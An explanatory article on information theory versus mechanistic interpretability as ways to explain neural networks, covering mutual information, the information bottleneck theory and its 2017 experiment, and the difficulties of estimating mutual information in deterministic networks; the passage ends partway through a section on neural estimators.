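# Information theory and mechanistic interpretability as ways of explaining neural networks

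## What do the two approaches measure, and what do they try to explain?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network performs a task well. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not set each weight themselves, and training does not produce an explanation of how the finished network works. Anyone with access to the network can record every weight and every intermediate value. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that networks are hard to explain because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden.

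Researchers use both information theory and mechanistic interpretability to try to explain how neural networks work. Information theory, the mathematics of compressing and transmitting data, measures in bits how strongly one quantity in the network depends on another. Mechanistic interpretability describes which components of the network produce a given behaviour, and in what order.

### Layers and transformers

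In the simplest design, the feedforward network, computation runs through a sequence of layers. The input X is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new list, its activations. With T for the activations of a layer, the rule that Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, start from is

Tₖ = σ(WₖTₖ₋₁ + bₖ), with T₀ = X.

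Here Wₖ is a table of weights, bₖ is a list of constant offsets, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each number separately. A common choice is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each number in the layer's output is the activation of one neuron. The last layer gives a prediction of the target Y, such as the label "cat". Training, usually by stochastic gradient descent, compares predictions with known targets and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times.

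Once training stops, an ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. If the input X is drawn at random from some distribution, a layer's activations T vary with it, so T is a random variable too. In this sense, T is a representation of X.

Current language models are transformers, which have a different layout. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector starts off what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each position in the text has its own stream, and every later component reads from it and adds its result back in. A block of the network has two steps:

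T′ₖ = Tₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(Tₖ₋₁)
Tₖ = T′ₖ + MLPₖ(T′ₖ)

Attn stands for a set of attention heads that work in parallel, and MLP for a multi-layer perceptron, a small feedforward network. Both formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The stream at any depth is the original token vectors plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added so far. A final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, and the scores become probabilities.

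Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much weight the other position receives. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head takes information from is separable from what information it takes. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It maps the vector to a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts.

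### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Information theory starts from surprise. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a certain event carries none and a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The measure ignores meaning. As Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, stresses, only the probability of the event counts and not its importance. Entropy is the average surprise of a random variable:

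H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

A small example shows how all the quantities behave. Let X be the results of two fair coin flips, and let the target Y be the result of the first. X has four equally likely values, so H(X) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the maximum for a variable with four values. Y has two equally likely values, so H(Y) = 1 bit.

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about X that remains after someone has observed T:

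H(X|T) = Σ p(t) H(X|T = t).

A particular observation can increase uncertainty, even though observations never increase it on average. Suppose Z is 1 if at least one of the two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Z is 1 three times in four, so its entropy is about 0.81 bits. If the first bit is 0, Z equals the second bit, so its entropy rises to 1 bit. If the first bit is 1, Z must be 1, so its entropy falls to 0. The two cases are equally likely, so the average entropy of Z after seeing the first bit is 0.5 bits.

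Mutual information is the size of that average reduction:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing T reduces uncertainty about X by as many bits as knowing X reduces uncertainty about T. It is zero only if the two variables are independent, and it cannot exceed the entropy of either. The mutual information of a variable with itself is its entropy.

Let T be a layer that receives the two bits. If T copies X, no uncertainty remains about X or Y. If T keeps only the first bit, Y is still certain, but 1 bit of uncertainty remains about X because the second flip is unknown. If T is constant, it removes no uncertainty about X or Y.

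| T holds | H(X\|T) | I(X;T) | H(Y\|T) | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both bits | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| the first bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a constant | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Noise produces values between whole bits. If T holds the first bit but flips it at random one time in ten, both I(X;T) and I(T;Y) drop from 1 to about 0.53 bits. If T holds only the second bit, it keeps half of the input but no information about Y, so I(X;T) = 1 and I(T;Y) = 0.

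The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same values:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), is the average number of extra bits per symbol needed to compress data from P with a code designed for Q. It is zero only if P and Q are the same, and it is not symmetric. If P is a coin that always lands heads and Q is a fair coin, D(P‖Q) is 1 bit, but D(Q‖P) is infinite because a code designed for P has no codeword for tails.

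Mutual information is itself a KL divergence. It measures how far the joint distribution of X and T is from what it would be if the two were independent:

I(X;T) = D(p(x,t)‖p(x)p(t)).

When T copies the two bits, each of the four matching pairs has probability 1/4, compared with 1/16 if T were independent of the bits. The ratio is 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2 bits, as in the table.

### What processing can and cannot change

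Two theorems make these quantities attractive for layered networks. One is the data processing inequality. If T₂ depends on X only through T₁, then

I(X;T₂) ≤ I(X;T₁).

The proof starts from the definition I(X;T₂) = H(X) − H(X|T₂). Knowing T₁ as well as T₂ cannot raise the average uncertainty about X, so I(X;T₂) is at most H(X) − H(X|T₁,T₂). Once T₁ is known, T₂ adds nothing about X, so this bound equals H(X) − H(X|T₁), which is I(X;T₁).

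The same argument applies to the target. In a feedforward network, each layer receives input only from the one before it, so neither I(X;T) nor I(T;Y) can increase from one layer to the next. Tishby and Zaslavsky conclude that information about Y lost in one layer cannot be recovered in a later one. In the two-bit example, if the first layer keeps only the second flip, later layers cannot recover the first flip.

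In a transformer, the inequality applies to the residual stream at all positions together, which forms such a chain from block to block. It does not apply to the stream at a single position, because attention heads bring in information from elsewhere in the text, or to a series of single heads, because the stream carries information past each of them.

The other theorem is that invertible maps leave mutual information unchanged. If f is one-to-one, so that T can be recovered exactly from f(T), then I(f(T);Y) = I(T;Y). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves this by applying the data processing inequality twice. Going from T to f(T) cannot increase the information about Y, and neither can going back, so the two quantities must be equal.

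Suppose, for example, that one of a layer's two neurons holds the second bit and the other holds the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. These two values determine both original bits, so I(X;T) = 2 and I(T;Y) = 1, as for the plain copy. But neither neuron on its own carries any information about Y.

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) see this invariance as a reason to use mutual information. They treat the whole layer as one random variable and regard two layers as equivalent if an invertible map connects them, even if the individual neurons encode entirely different things. They also note that randomly relabeling the input patterns would leave the mutual information unchanged, so for a deterministic rule it cannot be used to distinguish a simple rule from a very complex one. To address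 this, they make the rule slightly noisy, so that inputs near the boundary between two labels get less certain labels.

### Two aims

The information-theoretic programme looks for a few quantities that describe a whole layer or model and explain why training works. It mainly tries to explain generalisation, which is good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. According to Simon and colleagues' summary of the idea, learning extracts the information in a dataset that is useful for prediction and discards the rest, and a network generalises well when it compresses the data into its weights or hidden representations. Tishby and Zaslavsky also hoped to answer more practical questions, such as how many layers and how much data a network needs. Their proposal rests on the information bottleneck, the trade-off between keeping little information about the input X and much about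 the target Y.

In this programme, the natural quantities to report about a layer are I(X;T) and I(T;Y). Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby call them order parameters, the physicist's term for a few numbers that summarise the state of a system with very many parts. They call interpreting a single neuron or weight "practically meaningless", arguing that many different networks perform a task about equally well. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) still uses this approach, plotting the same two quantities for each layer at each stage of training. Its networks have neurons that take only discrete values, which keeps the quantities finite, as in the two-bit example.

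Mechanistic interpretability starts from a network's components. Elhage and colleagues compare the work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program, and they began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. The newer survey by Barez and colleagues sets a weaker standard. It counts an analysis as mechanistic if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims through interventions, which means changing an internal activation or component and observing what happens to the output. The typical product is a circuit, a subgraph of the network's components that carries out one behaviour.

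Simon and colleagues observe that there is no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and consider it still largely qualitative. They find this natural because functions that carry meaning are hard to express in equations.

Mechanistic researchers also use formulas from information theory, though the two approaches have different aims. Barez and colleagues list mutual information as a way to estimate how strongly a representation encodes a property, and KL divergence as a way to compare a model's output before and after an intervention. They add that these quantities do not directly establish a causal mechanism.

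### The two-bit network under each description

We can compare the two approaches on a network with two input neurons x₁ and x₂, a hidden layer T with neurons t₁ and t₂, and an output that should equal Y, the first bit.

Suppose first that t₁ copies x₁, t₂ copies x₂, and the output copies t₁. A researcher using information theory would find that the layer keeps both bits of the input and the full 1 bit about the target, so half of what it keeps is irrelevant to the task. A researcher using mechanistic interpretability would trace a path from x₁ through t₁ to the output and find that the output gives t₂ no weight. They would then test the path by overwriting t₁ and t₂ separately on the input (1, 0), for which the output is 1. Overwriting t₁ with 0 changes the output to 0, but overwriting t₂ has no effect.

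If the weights from x₂ are zero, t₂ is always 0, so I(X;T) falls to 1 bit while I(T;Y) stays at 1 bit. The layer now holds exactly the information the task needs. The path from x₁ to the output is unchanged and passes the same test. The mechanistic report adds that the second bit is lost at the weights leading into the hidden layer.

When the layer is constant, both numbers are 0, and no method can predict Y from T better than a coin toss. Mechanistically, no path connects the input to the output, and the offsets alone determine the output. The connection from t₁ to the output may still be intact, in which case manually setting t₁ to 1 would switch the output, even though no input does.

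The layer that stores the second bit and the exclusive-or has the same pair of numbers as the plain copy, 2 and 1, but its mechanism is different. The rest of the network has to combine both neurons to recover the first bit. A single sigmoid neuron cannot do this, because no straight line separates the cases where the answer is 1 from those where it is 0, so the network needs at least one more hidden layer before the output. Overwriting either neuron with its opposite value flips the answer.

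## What does the information bottleneck theory say about how networks learn?

In the two-bit network, a hidden layer that copies both bits keeps one bit that the task does not need. The information bottleneck theory counts that surplus bit against the representation. Its proponents also argue that ordinary training moves a network's layers towards representations without surplus information, although no part of the training procedure explicitly requires this.

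### The bottleneck objective

The information bottleneck method predates its application to deep networks. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) set out to define the relevant information in a signal. In speech, one of their examples, a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave but preserves the words. Standard lossy compression theory requires an engineer to choose a measure of error in advance, and nobody knows the right one for speech. Tishby and colleagues instead used a second variable, Y, to determine which information is relevant, so the words are relevant if Y is the transcript and the voice is relevant if Y is the speaker's identity.

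They looked for the rule p(t|x), the probability of each value of T given each input, that minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

The first term is a cost and the second is a credit. The number β sets the exchange rate: a bit about Y is worth up to β bits about X. At β = 0 the best T is a constant, and larger values of β allow more detail. The objective takes these values in the two-bit example, where Y is the first bit:

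| T holds | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective | At β = 0.5 | At β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both bits | 2 | 1 | 2 − β | 1.5 | 0 |
| the first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 − β | 0.5 | −1 |
| the first bit, flipped one time in ten | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53(1 − β) | 0.27 | −0.53 |
| the second bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constant is best when β is below 1, and the first bit is best when β is above 1. No other representation can beat them, because T cannot hold more information about Y than about X. Copying both bits scores one bit worse than copying only the first, however large β is.

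The information plane is a graph with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. The information curve shows the highest achievable I(T;Y) for each value of I(X;T). In the two-bit example, the curve rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then stays flat to (2, 1). At β = 1, every point on the rising part scores 0, so this value of β does not determine a single point. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby avoid this problem by considering only targets with some noise. The curve then bends, its slope at each point is 1/β, and each β corresponds to a single point.

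The best p(t|x) satisfies an equation that Tishby and colleagues derived from the objective. With the divergence in bits, it is

p(t|x) = [p(t) / Z(x,β)] · 2^(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))),

where Z(x,β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence compares what the input x implies about the target with what the value t implies about it. An input therefore goes mostly to values of T that give nearly the same prediction of Y, and β controls how strictly. Two inputs with identical implications for Y must receive identical treatment. In the two-bit example this rules out the full copy, since (1, 0) and (1, 1) imply the same label.

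The equation can be checked on a noisy target, where Y is the first bit of X flipped one time in ten. At β ≈ 1.81, the best T is also the first bit flipped one time in ten. When the first bit is 1, Y is 1 with probability 0.9. The probability that Y is 1 is 0.82 given T = 1 and 0.18 given T = 0. The divergences of these two distributions from the first are about 0.04 and 1.79 bits. With these values, the equation makes T = 1 nine times as likely as T = 0 when the first bit is 1, which matches the assumed flip rate. This T holds 0.53 bits about X and 0.32 of the 0.53 bits that X contains about Y.

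The right-hand side of the equation depends on p(t) and p(y|t), which depend in turn on p(t|x). To solve it, one guesses p(t|x), calculates the other two distributions, updates the guess and repeats. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) point out in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that the procedure converges only locally, and that it requires finite sets of values and a known joint distribution of X and Y.

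### Why good layers should lie near the curve

Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the method to networks by assigning each layer a point in the information plane. The data processing inequality means that the path from the first layer to the last can never go right or up. In an ideal network, the path would move left as layers discarded irrelevant information, without moving down. Prediction error measures only the quality of a network's output, but distance from the information curve would measure the quality of every hidden layer as well. They also suggested that deeper layers correspond to lower values of β.

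Their reason for expecting good layers to lie near the curve concerns limited data. A network learns from n examples, and the I(T;Y) measured on those examples can exceed the true value. Tishby had earlier proved, with Shamir and Sabato, that the excess is at most of order

K|Y| / √n,

where K is the number of values T can take and |Y| is the number of labels. Tishby and Zaslavsky replaced K with 2^I(X;T), the effective number of values, so each bit of compression halves the possible excess. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula. The raw input contains at least as much information about Y as any layer, but it has so many values that the guarantee is poor.

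They concluded that "compression is thus necessary for generalization", which is a stronger claim than the bound supports. The bound guarantees that a compressed layer's measured information is reliable, but an uncompressed layer may still generalise well without that guarantee. They also saw no reason to believe that existing training algorithms reached the optimum, and hoped the theory would lead to better ones.

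### The 2017 experiment

Two years later, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that ordinary training brought layers very close to the curve. They used a task small enough that they could calculate everything. Each input had 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns and an H(X) of 12 bits. The label depended on a property of the pattern that rotating the sphere does not change. The patterns fall into 64 groups under rotation, so a representation needs at most 6 bits to keep everything relevant to the label. With a little noise in the labels, I(X;Y) was about 0.99 bits.

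The networks had fully connected layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Their hidden neurons used the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each neuron's activation fell into. They ran all 4,096 patterns through the network, including those it had not trained on, so I(T;Y) measured generalisation as well as fit to the training set.

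For a deterministic network, this estimate of I(X;T) is the entropy of the binned layer. If every pattern produces a different combination of bins, the estimate is 12 bits. If the patterns divide equally between two combinations, it is 1 bit. A fall in the estimate therefore means that more inputs share the same bins. Whether the layer has also lost information became a central dispute.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, each on a random 85% of the patterns. The layers followed similar paths in all 50. I(T;Y) rose quickly during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), and I(X;T) slowly fell for most of the remaining thousands. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby expected I(T;Y) to rise because training rewards accurate prediction, but the fall in I(X;T) surprised them because the training objective contained no penalty for complex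 representations.

They then tested whether the trained layers were optimal. For each layer, they put the measured p(y|t) into the bottleneck equation and searched for the β that gave the p(t|x) closest to the layer's own. The layers were close to the information curve, and the best-fitting β fell with depth, as the 2015 paper had suggested.

From these results they built an explanation of deep learning that makes three separate claims:

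- Training has a short fitting phase and then a long compression phase.
- The randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes the compression.
- Compression is largely why deep networks generalise well.

Each claim could be true without the next. For instance, a network might compress for a reason other than noise, or compress without generalising better.

The evidence for two phases comes from the information-plane paths. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found similar paths with a second artificial task that lacked the first task's rotational symmetry. On MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit recognition problem, they checked only the gradients and did not estimate mutual information. They expected the pattern to hold in larger networks, but Saxe and colleagues soon reported networks that learned without a compression phase.

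### Noise as the cause of compression

Stochastic gradient descent calculates each adjustment to the weights from a small random batch of examples, so the adjustments vary from batch to batch. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby compared the average gradient in each layer with its variation between batches. Early in training, in what they called the drift phase, the average was much larger and the weights moved steadily towards lower error. After about 350 epochs, in what they called the diffusion phase, the error was small and the variation outweighed the average, so the weights moved almost at random. This change came at about the same epoch as the network switched from fitting to compression.

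Their explanation is that random movement spreads the weights over all the settings that keep training error low. They argue that this maximises the entropy of the weights, which in turn maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input given the layer. Since H(X) is fixed, I(X;T) falls. The 2017 paper did not prove that maximising the entropy of the weights maximises H(X|T).

Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis by the same researcher under another spelling, offers a derivation. It splits the weights into their values W* at the end of drift and the random change δW that builds up afterwards. Before the nonlinear function, the next layer receives

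W*T + δW T + a small measurement noise.

Shwartz-Ziv treats W*T as a signal and δW T as noise, as in a radio channel. For wide layers, this gives a limit on the information passing between neighbouring layers:

I(Tₖ₋₁;Tₖ) ≤ ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + Aᵢ/λᵢ).

Aᵢ is the strength of the signal in direction i, and λᵢ is the size of the accumulated random change in that direction. Training holds λᵢ steady in directions where a change would affect the training error. In other directions λᵢ keeps growing, so Aᵢ/λᵢ shrinks and those directions carry less and less information. The derivation does not depend on the choice of nonlinear function. Its weak point is that it treats δW T as noise. The weights have fixed values at any moment, so δW T is a function of the same activations T and can carry information about the input.

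When Shwartz-Ziv varied the batch size in experiments for the thesis, the start of diffusion and the start of compression shifted together. In a tanh network trained on MNIST, the binned estimate of I(X;T) and the theoretical limit both fell during diffusion. For ResNet-32, a larger image classifier, Shwartz-Ziv reports a fall in the limit but no direct estimate of I(X;T). The matching times are consistent with noise causing compression, but testing this directly would require training the same network without the noise.

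If diffusion does cause compression, it might also explain why depth helps. In simple diffusion, entropy grows with the logarithm of time, so the time needed for compression grows exponentially with the number of bits to remove. If removing b bits takes 2^b units of time, one layer needs 64 units to remove 6 bits, but three layers that remove 2 bits each need only 12 in total. In the 2017 experiment, networks with one hidden layer still lacked much of the information about the label after 10,000 epochs, while networks with six hidden layers captured nearly all of it within 400.

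### Compression as the cause of generalisation

The thesis supports the link to generalisation with an input-compression bound. It starts from a standard result about a fixed set of possible prediction rules, or hypotheses. For one rule, the probability that its average error on n independent examples differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). For a set of |H| rules, the probability that any of them differs by that much is at most |H| times as large. Setting this total to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

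gap² ≤ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n,

where the gap is the difference between training error and true error.

The next step is to count the rules that use only T. If X has many components, nearly all its probability falls on about 2^H(X) typical inputs. Each value of T groups together about 2^H(X|T) of them, which leaves 2^H(X) / 2^H(X|T) = 2^I(X;T) groups. A rule with yes-or-no answers gives one answer per group, so there are 2^(2^I(X;T)) possible rules. The logarithm of that number is at most 2^I(X;T), which therefore replaces ln|H|:

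gap² ≤ (2^I(X;T) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n.

With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05, and errors measured from 0 to 1, the gap is at most 0.45 if T keeps 12 bits about the input and at most 0.06 if it keeps 6. Above about 14.3 bits, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. While the first term dominates, removing one bit has the same effect on the bound as doubling the number of examples.

The bound assumes that the input has very many components, each depending directly on only a few others, as a pixel might depend on its neighbours. It also assumes that the loss has an upper limit and that no label is completely certain given the input. The bound covers only typical inputs.

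A more serious difficulty, which Shwartz-Ziv acknowledges, is that the counting argument requires the map from X to T to be independent of the training examples, but a network learns this map from them. Suppose a network memorises its training set. It sends training inputs with label 1 to one value of T and those with label 0 to another, and it sorts new inputs between the two at random. T then holds at most 1 bit about X, so the formula allows only a tiny gap. Yet the network makes no errors on the training set and does no better than chance on new inputs.

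Shwartz-Ziv replies that diffusion prevents this kind of overfitting. A second worry is that a very large number of random maps share the same low I(X;T) and the bound does not count them. A similar reply is that training almost never reaches most of these maps. Both replies rely on the account of noise, so the bound can establish the link to generalisation only if that account is right. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy wrote in 2020 that nobody had found a rigorous connection between the binned estimate of I(X;T) and generalisation error.

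In the 2017 experiment, compression did harm when Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained on only 5% of the patterns. The fitting phase looked much the same as before, but the compression phase sharply reduced I(T;Y). They attributed this overfitting largely to compression, which had discarded relevant information along with the irrelevant. With 85% of the patterns, I(T;Y) mostly continued to rise as the layers compressed.

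## Can mutual information be measured inside a deterministic network?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated I(X;T) by sorting a layer's activations into bins and computing the entropy of the result, and the compression they reported was a fall in this estimate. In exact arithmetic, the true I(X;T) of those layers would have stayed at 12 bits throughout training. In an ordinary network, the true value is usually either infinite or constant, so it provides almost no information about what the network has learned.

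### Why the true value is infinite or constant

Suppose the input X is a number chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and a neuron copies it, so T = X. The first binary digit of T shows which half of the range X lies in, which is 1 bit of information, and the first k digits give k bits. Since the digits are a function of T, T holds at least as much information about X as they do, by the data processing inequality. This is true for every k, so I(X;T) is infinite.

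If the neuron computes tanh(wX) instead, I(X;T) is still infinite for any w other than 0, because the map is one-to-one. It also stays infinite when the layer discards part of the input, for example when X consists of two independent numbers and the layer copies only the first.

*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves more generally that if the input has a continuous part, I(X;T) is infinite in every hidden layer for almost every choice of weights. The proof covers tanh, the sigmoid and the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The plain ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so a range of inputs can produce the same activation, and I(X;T) can be finite if the activations take only discrete values.

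For discrete activations the calculation is short. Once the input is known, a deterministic layer leaves no uncertainty about T, so H(T|X) = 0 and

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T).

If no two inputs produce the same activations, H(T) equals H(X). Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that this is normal for tanh and sigmoid networks, since almost no choice of weights gives two inputs identical activations. The 2017 experiment had 4,096 equally likely input patterns, so every layer held 12 bits about the input, both before and after training. Because the activations identified the pattern, I(T;Y) was also fixed at I(X;Y), about 0.99 bits, and the true information plane for that experiment is a single point.

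The value can change only when two inputs start or stop producing the same activations. Amjad and Geiger conclude that gradient descent cannot minimise it directly, because its slope with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere.

### How the bin width decides whether compression appears

Goldfeld and colleagues use a small example that also shows what binning does. A single tanh neuron receives an input x of −3, −1, 1 or 3 and has to separate 3 from the other values. Its weight w grows during training, and its offset settles at about −2.3w, so the activation is about tanh(w(x − 2.3)).

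The binned estimate of I(X;T) is the entropy of the bin numbers. For four equally likely inputs and bins that start at −1, the results are:

| Weight w | Activations | Bins 1 wide | Bins 0.1 wide | Bins 0.000001 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.79, −0.58, −0.25, 0.14 | 0.81 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | −1.00, −1.00, −0.99, 0.89 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | 2 bits |

At w = 2 and a width of 0.1, three activations share the bin from −1 to −0.9 and the fourth has a bin to itself. The entropy is therefore ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4, or 0.81 bits. As w grows from 0.2 to 2, the estimate falls by more than half with bins 0.1 wide, but does not change with bins ten times wider or with extremely narrow ones. The true value is 2 bits in both rows, because the four activations always differ from one another.

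When Goldfeld and colleagues recalculated the binned estimates for the 2017 network with several bin sizes, the curves approached a flat line at 12 bits as the bins shrank.

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) gives a larger example with 512 data points in four well-separated clusters. The estimate is about 2 bits if each cluster has its own bin, close to 0 if one bin covers everything, and about 9 bits if every point has its own bin. Shrinking all the activations by the same factor has the same effect as widening the bins. A falling estimate may therefore mean that the inputs have gathered into clusters, or only that the activations have become smaller.

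Other estimators have a setting similar to bin width. Kernel density estimators place a small bump of probability around each activation, and the width of the bump has much the same effect. Geiger concludes that information planes from different estimators are not comparable, even though their axes have the same labels.

Estimates can also violate the data processing inequality, which the true quantities always obey. Geiger describes a network with a layer of 2 neurons feeding a layer of 12. The binned estimate of I(X;T) was higher in the 12-neuron layer throughout training, because 12 neurons have many more possible combinations of bins than 2. The layers of the 2017 network became narrower with depth, which could by itself explain why the estimates fell from layer to layer.

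### What the estimates track

Goldfeld and colleagues wanted a version of I(X;T) that was finite and depended on the weights. They added independent Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron, both in training and in use:

Tₖ = f(Tₖ₋₁) + Z.

The noise is part of the network's operation, so each layer passes noisy values to the next and the data processing inequality holds. A small amount of noise hardly affects performance. On MNIST, convolutional networks made about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and 2,200 when it was 0.5. At low noise levels, the networks also learned representations similar to those of the deterministic network.

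When noise is added to a layer's activations, I(X;T) is roughly the logarithm of the number of inputs that can still be told apart from them. In the four-input example with noise of 0.01, all four activations start in the same place and then separate, so I(X;T) rises. As w keeps growing, tanh pushes the three activations of the first class towards −1. I(X;T) drops at about step 1,000, when two of them merge, and again at about step 10,000, when the third joins them. With much stronger noise, those three are indistinguishable from the start, so I(X;T) rises as the two classes move apart and never drops. The result therefore depends on the noise level, as it did on the bin width, but I(X;T) is now a true property of the noisy network.

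Goldfeld and colleagues found the same connection in a noisy version of the 2017 network, which classified 97% of test patterns correctly. In the fifth hidden layer, which has three neurons, I(X;T) rose until about epoch 28 as the activations spread out. It began to fall around epoch 80, when the activations started to cluster. Later, the tanh neurons saturated and pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations, and I(X;T) fell further.

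Training the network with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal prevented most neurons from saturating. The clusters did not form and the compression almost disappeared, while accuracy was 98%. A linear network did compress, so saturation is only one possible cause of clustering.

In these noisy networks, the entropy of the binned activations rose and fell with the true I(X;T), though their values differed. Goldfeld and colleagues inferred that earlier binning experiments on deterministic networks had tracked clustering, since those networks could not lose mutual information. The evidence for this is good in small networks, but in their MNIST network the binned entropy of whole layers stayed near its maximum even with only two bins per neuron, because almost every image still had its own combination of bins. Clustering did occur in that network, but they could detect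 it only by measuring distances between activations and looking at single neurons.

One reply is that clustering is the interesting part. Goldfeld and colleagues call it "the fundamental phenomenon of interest", and Geiger writes that the geometric reading gives the information plane "a renewed justification", since the plane summarises the geometry of a whole layer in two numbers.

An example from Amjad and Geiger supports this reply. They compare two networks whose outputs both determine the label, with the same I(X;T) and the same I(T;Y). A threshold at ½ separates the two classes in the first network, but the second needs a more complicated rule. Mutual information cannot distinguish the networks because it is unaffected by invertible maps. Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 at the threshold leaves 1 bit of information about the label in the first network's output and none in the second's.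 A coarse measurement can therefore show whether a simple rule could use the information, unlike the exact mutual information.

But theorems about mutual information do not automatically apply to a measure of clustering. The input-compression bound, for instance, uses 2^I(X;T) to limit the gap between training and test error. Substituting the binned value for I(X;T) does not make sense, because the later layers receive the exact activations rather than the bin numbers. The claim that clustering helps a network generalise therefore needs a separate argument.

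### How many samples an estimate needs

Even where mutual information is finite, researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of examples. The simplest method is the plug-in estimator, which replaces each probability in the entropy formula with an observed frequency. N inputs can produce at most N different activation patterns, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N, which is 9.97 bits for 1,000 inputs. A layer of 20 independent binary neurons, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, has an entropy of 20 bits, but the estimate from 1,000 inputs would be about half that.

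*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* tested the estimator on 1,000 samples of artificial binary data with known entropy, and the estimates became too low from about seven or eight neurons, well before the ceiling. A layer of d binary neurons has k = 2^d possible patterns, and the number of samples has to grow roughly as k²/log² k. By this rule, 800 samples are enough for about seven neurons and 10,000 for about ten. Each extra neuron requires nearly four times as many samples. The 375 networks trained for that paper also contain wider layers, but its information planes use only the layers narrow enough to measure.

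Saturation also ruins the estimate of I(T;Y). If every example in the sample has its own activation pattern, the pattern identifies the example and therefore its label. The estimate then equals the entropy of the labels, even if the network has learned nothing.

A better estimator cannot entirely remove the problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered every method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information. They required the bound to be correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. From 50 or more samples, they proved, such a method will with probability at least 0.96 return no more than

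2 ln N + 5 nats.

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. The limit is therefore about 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million, however large the true value is.

The reason is related to the birthday problem. Suppose that N draws from a source are all different. The source might have an unlimited number of values, or it might have only 100N² equally likely ones, in which case the chance of any repeat is about 0.5% and the entropy is only 2 log₂ N + 6.6 bits. The samples look alike in both cases, so a method whose lower bound on entropy must hold for the second source cannot return a higher bound for the first. The same restriction applies to mutual information, because it cannot exceed entropy.

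### Neural estimators

The limit matters most for estimators that train a second neural network, called the critic, to measure the first. The critic assigns a score g(x,t) to each pair of an input and a set of activations. It learns to score real pairs higher than mismatched ones, in which the activations come from a different input. The better it can tell them apart, the more information T must hold about X.

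MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, uses the inequality

I(X;T) ≥ E[g(x,t)] − ln E[e^g(x,t′)],

where E stands for an average, t comes from the same input x, and t′ comes from an input drawn independently. The best possible critic makes the two sides equal. The difficulty is the second average, because a few very rare pairs can dominate it.

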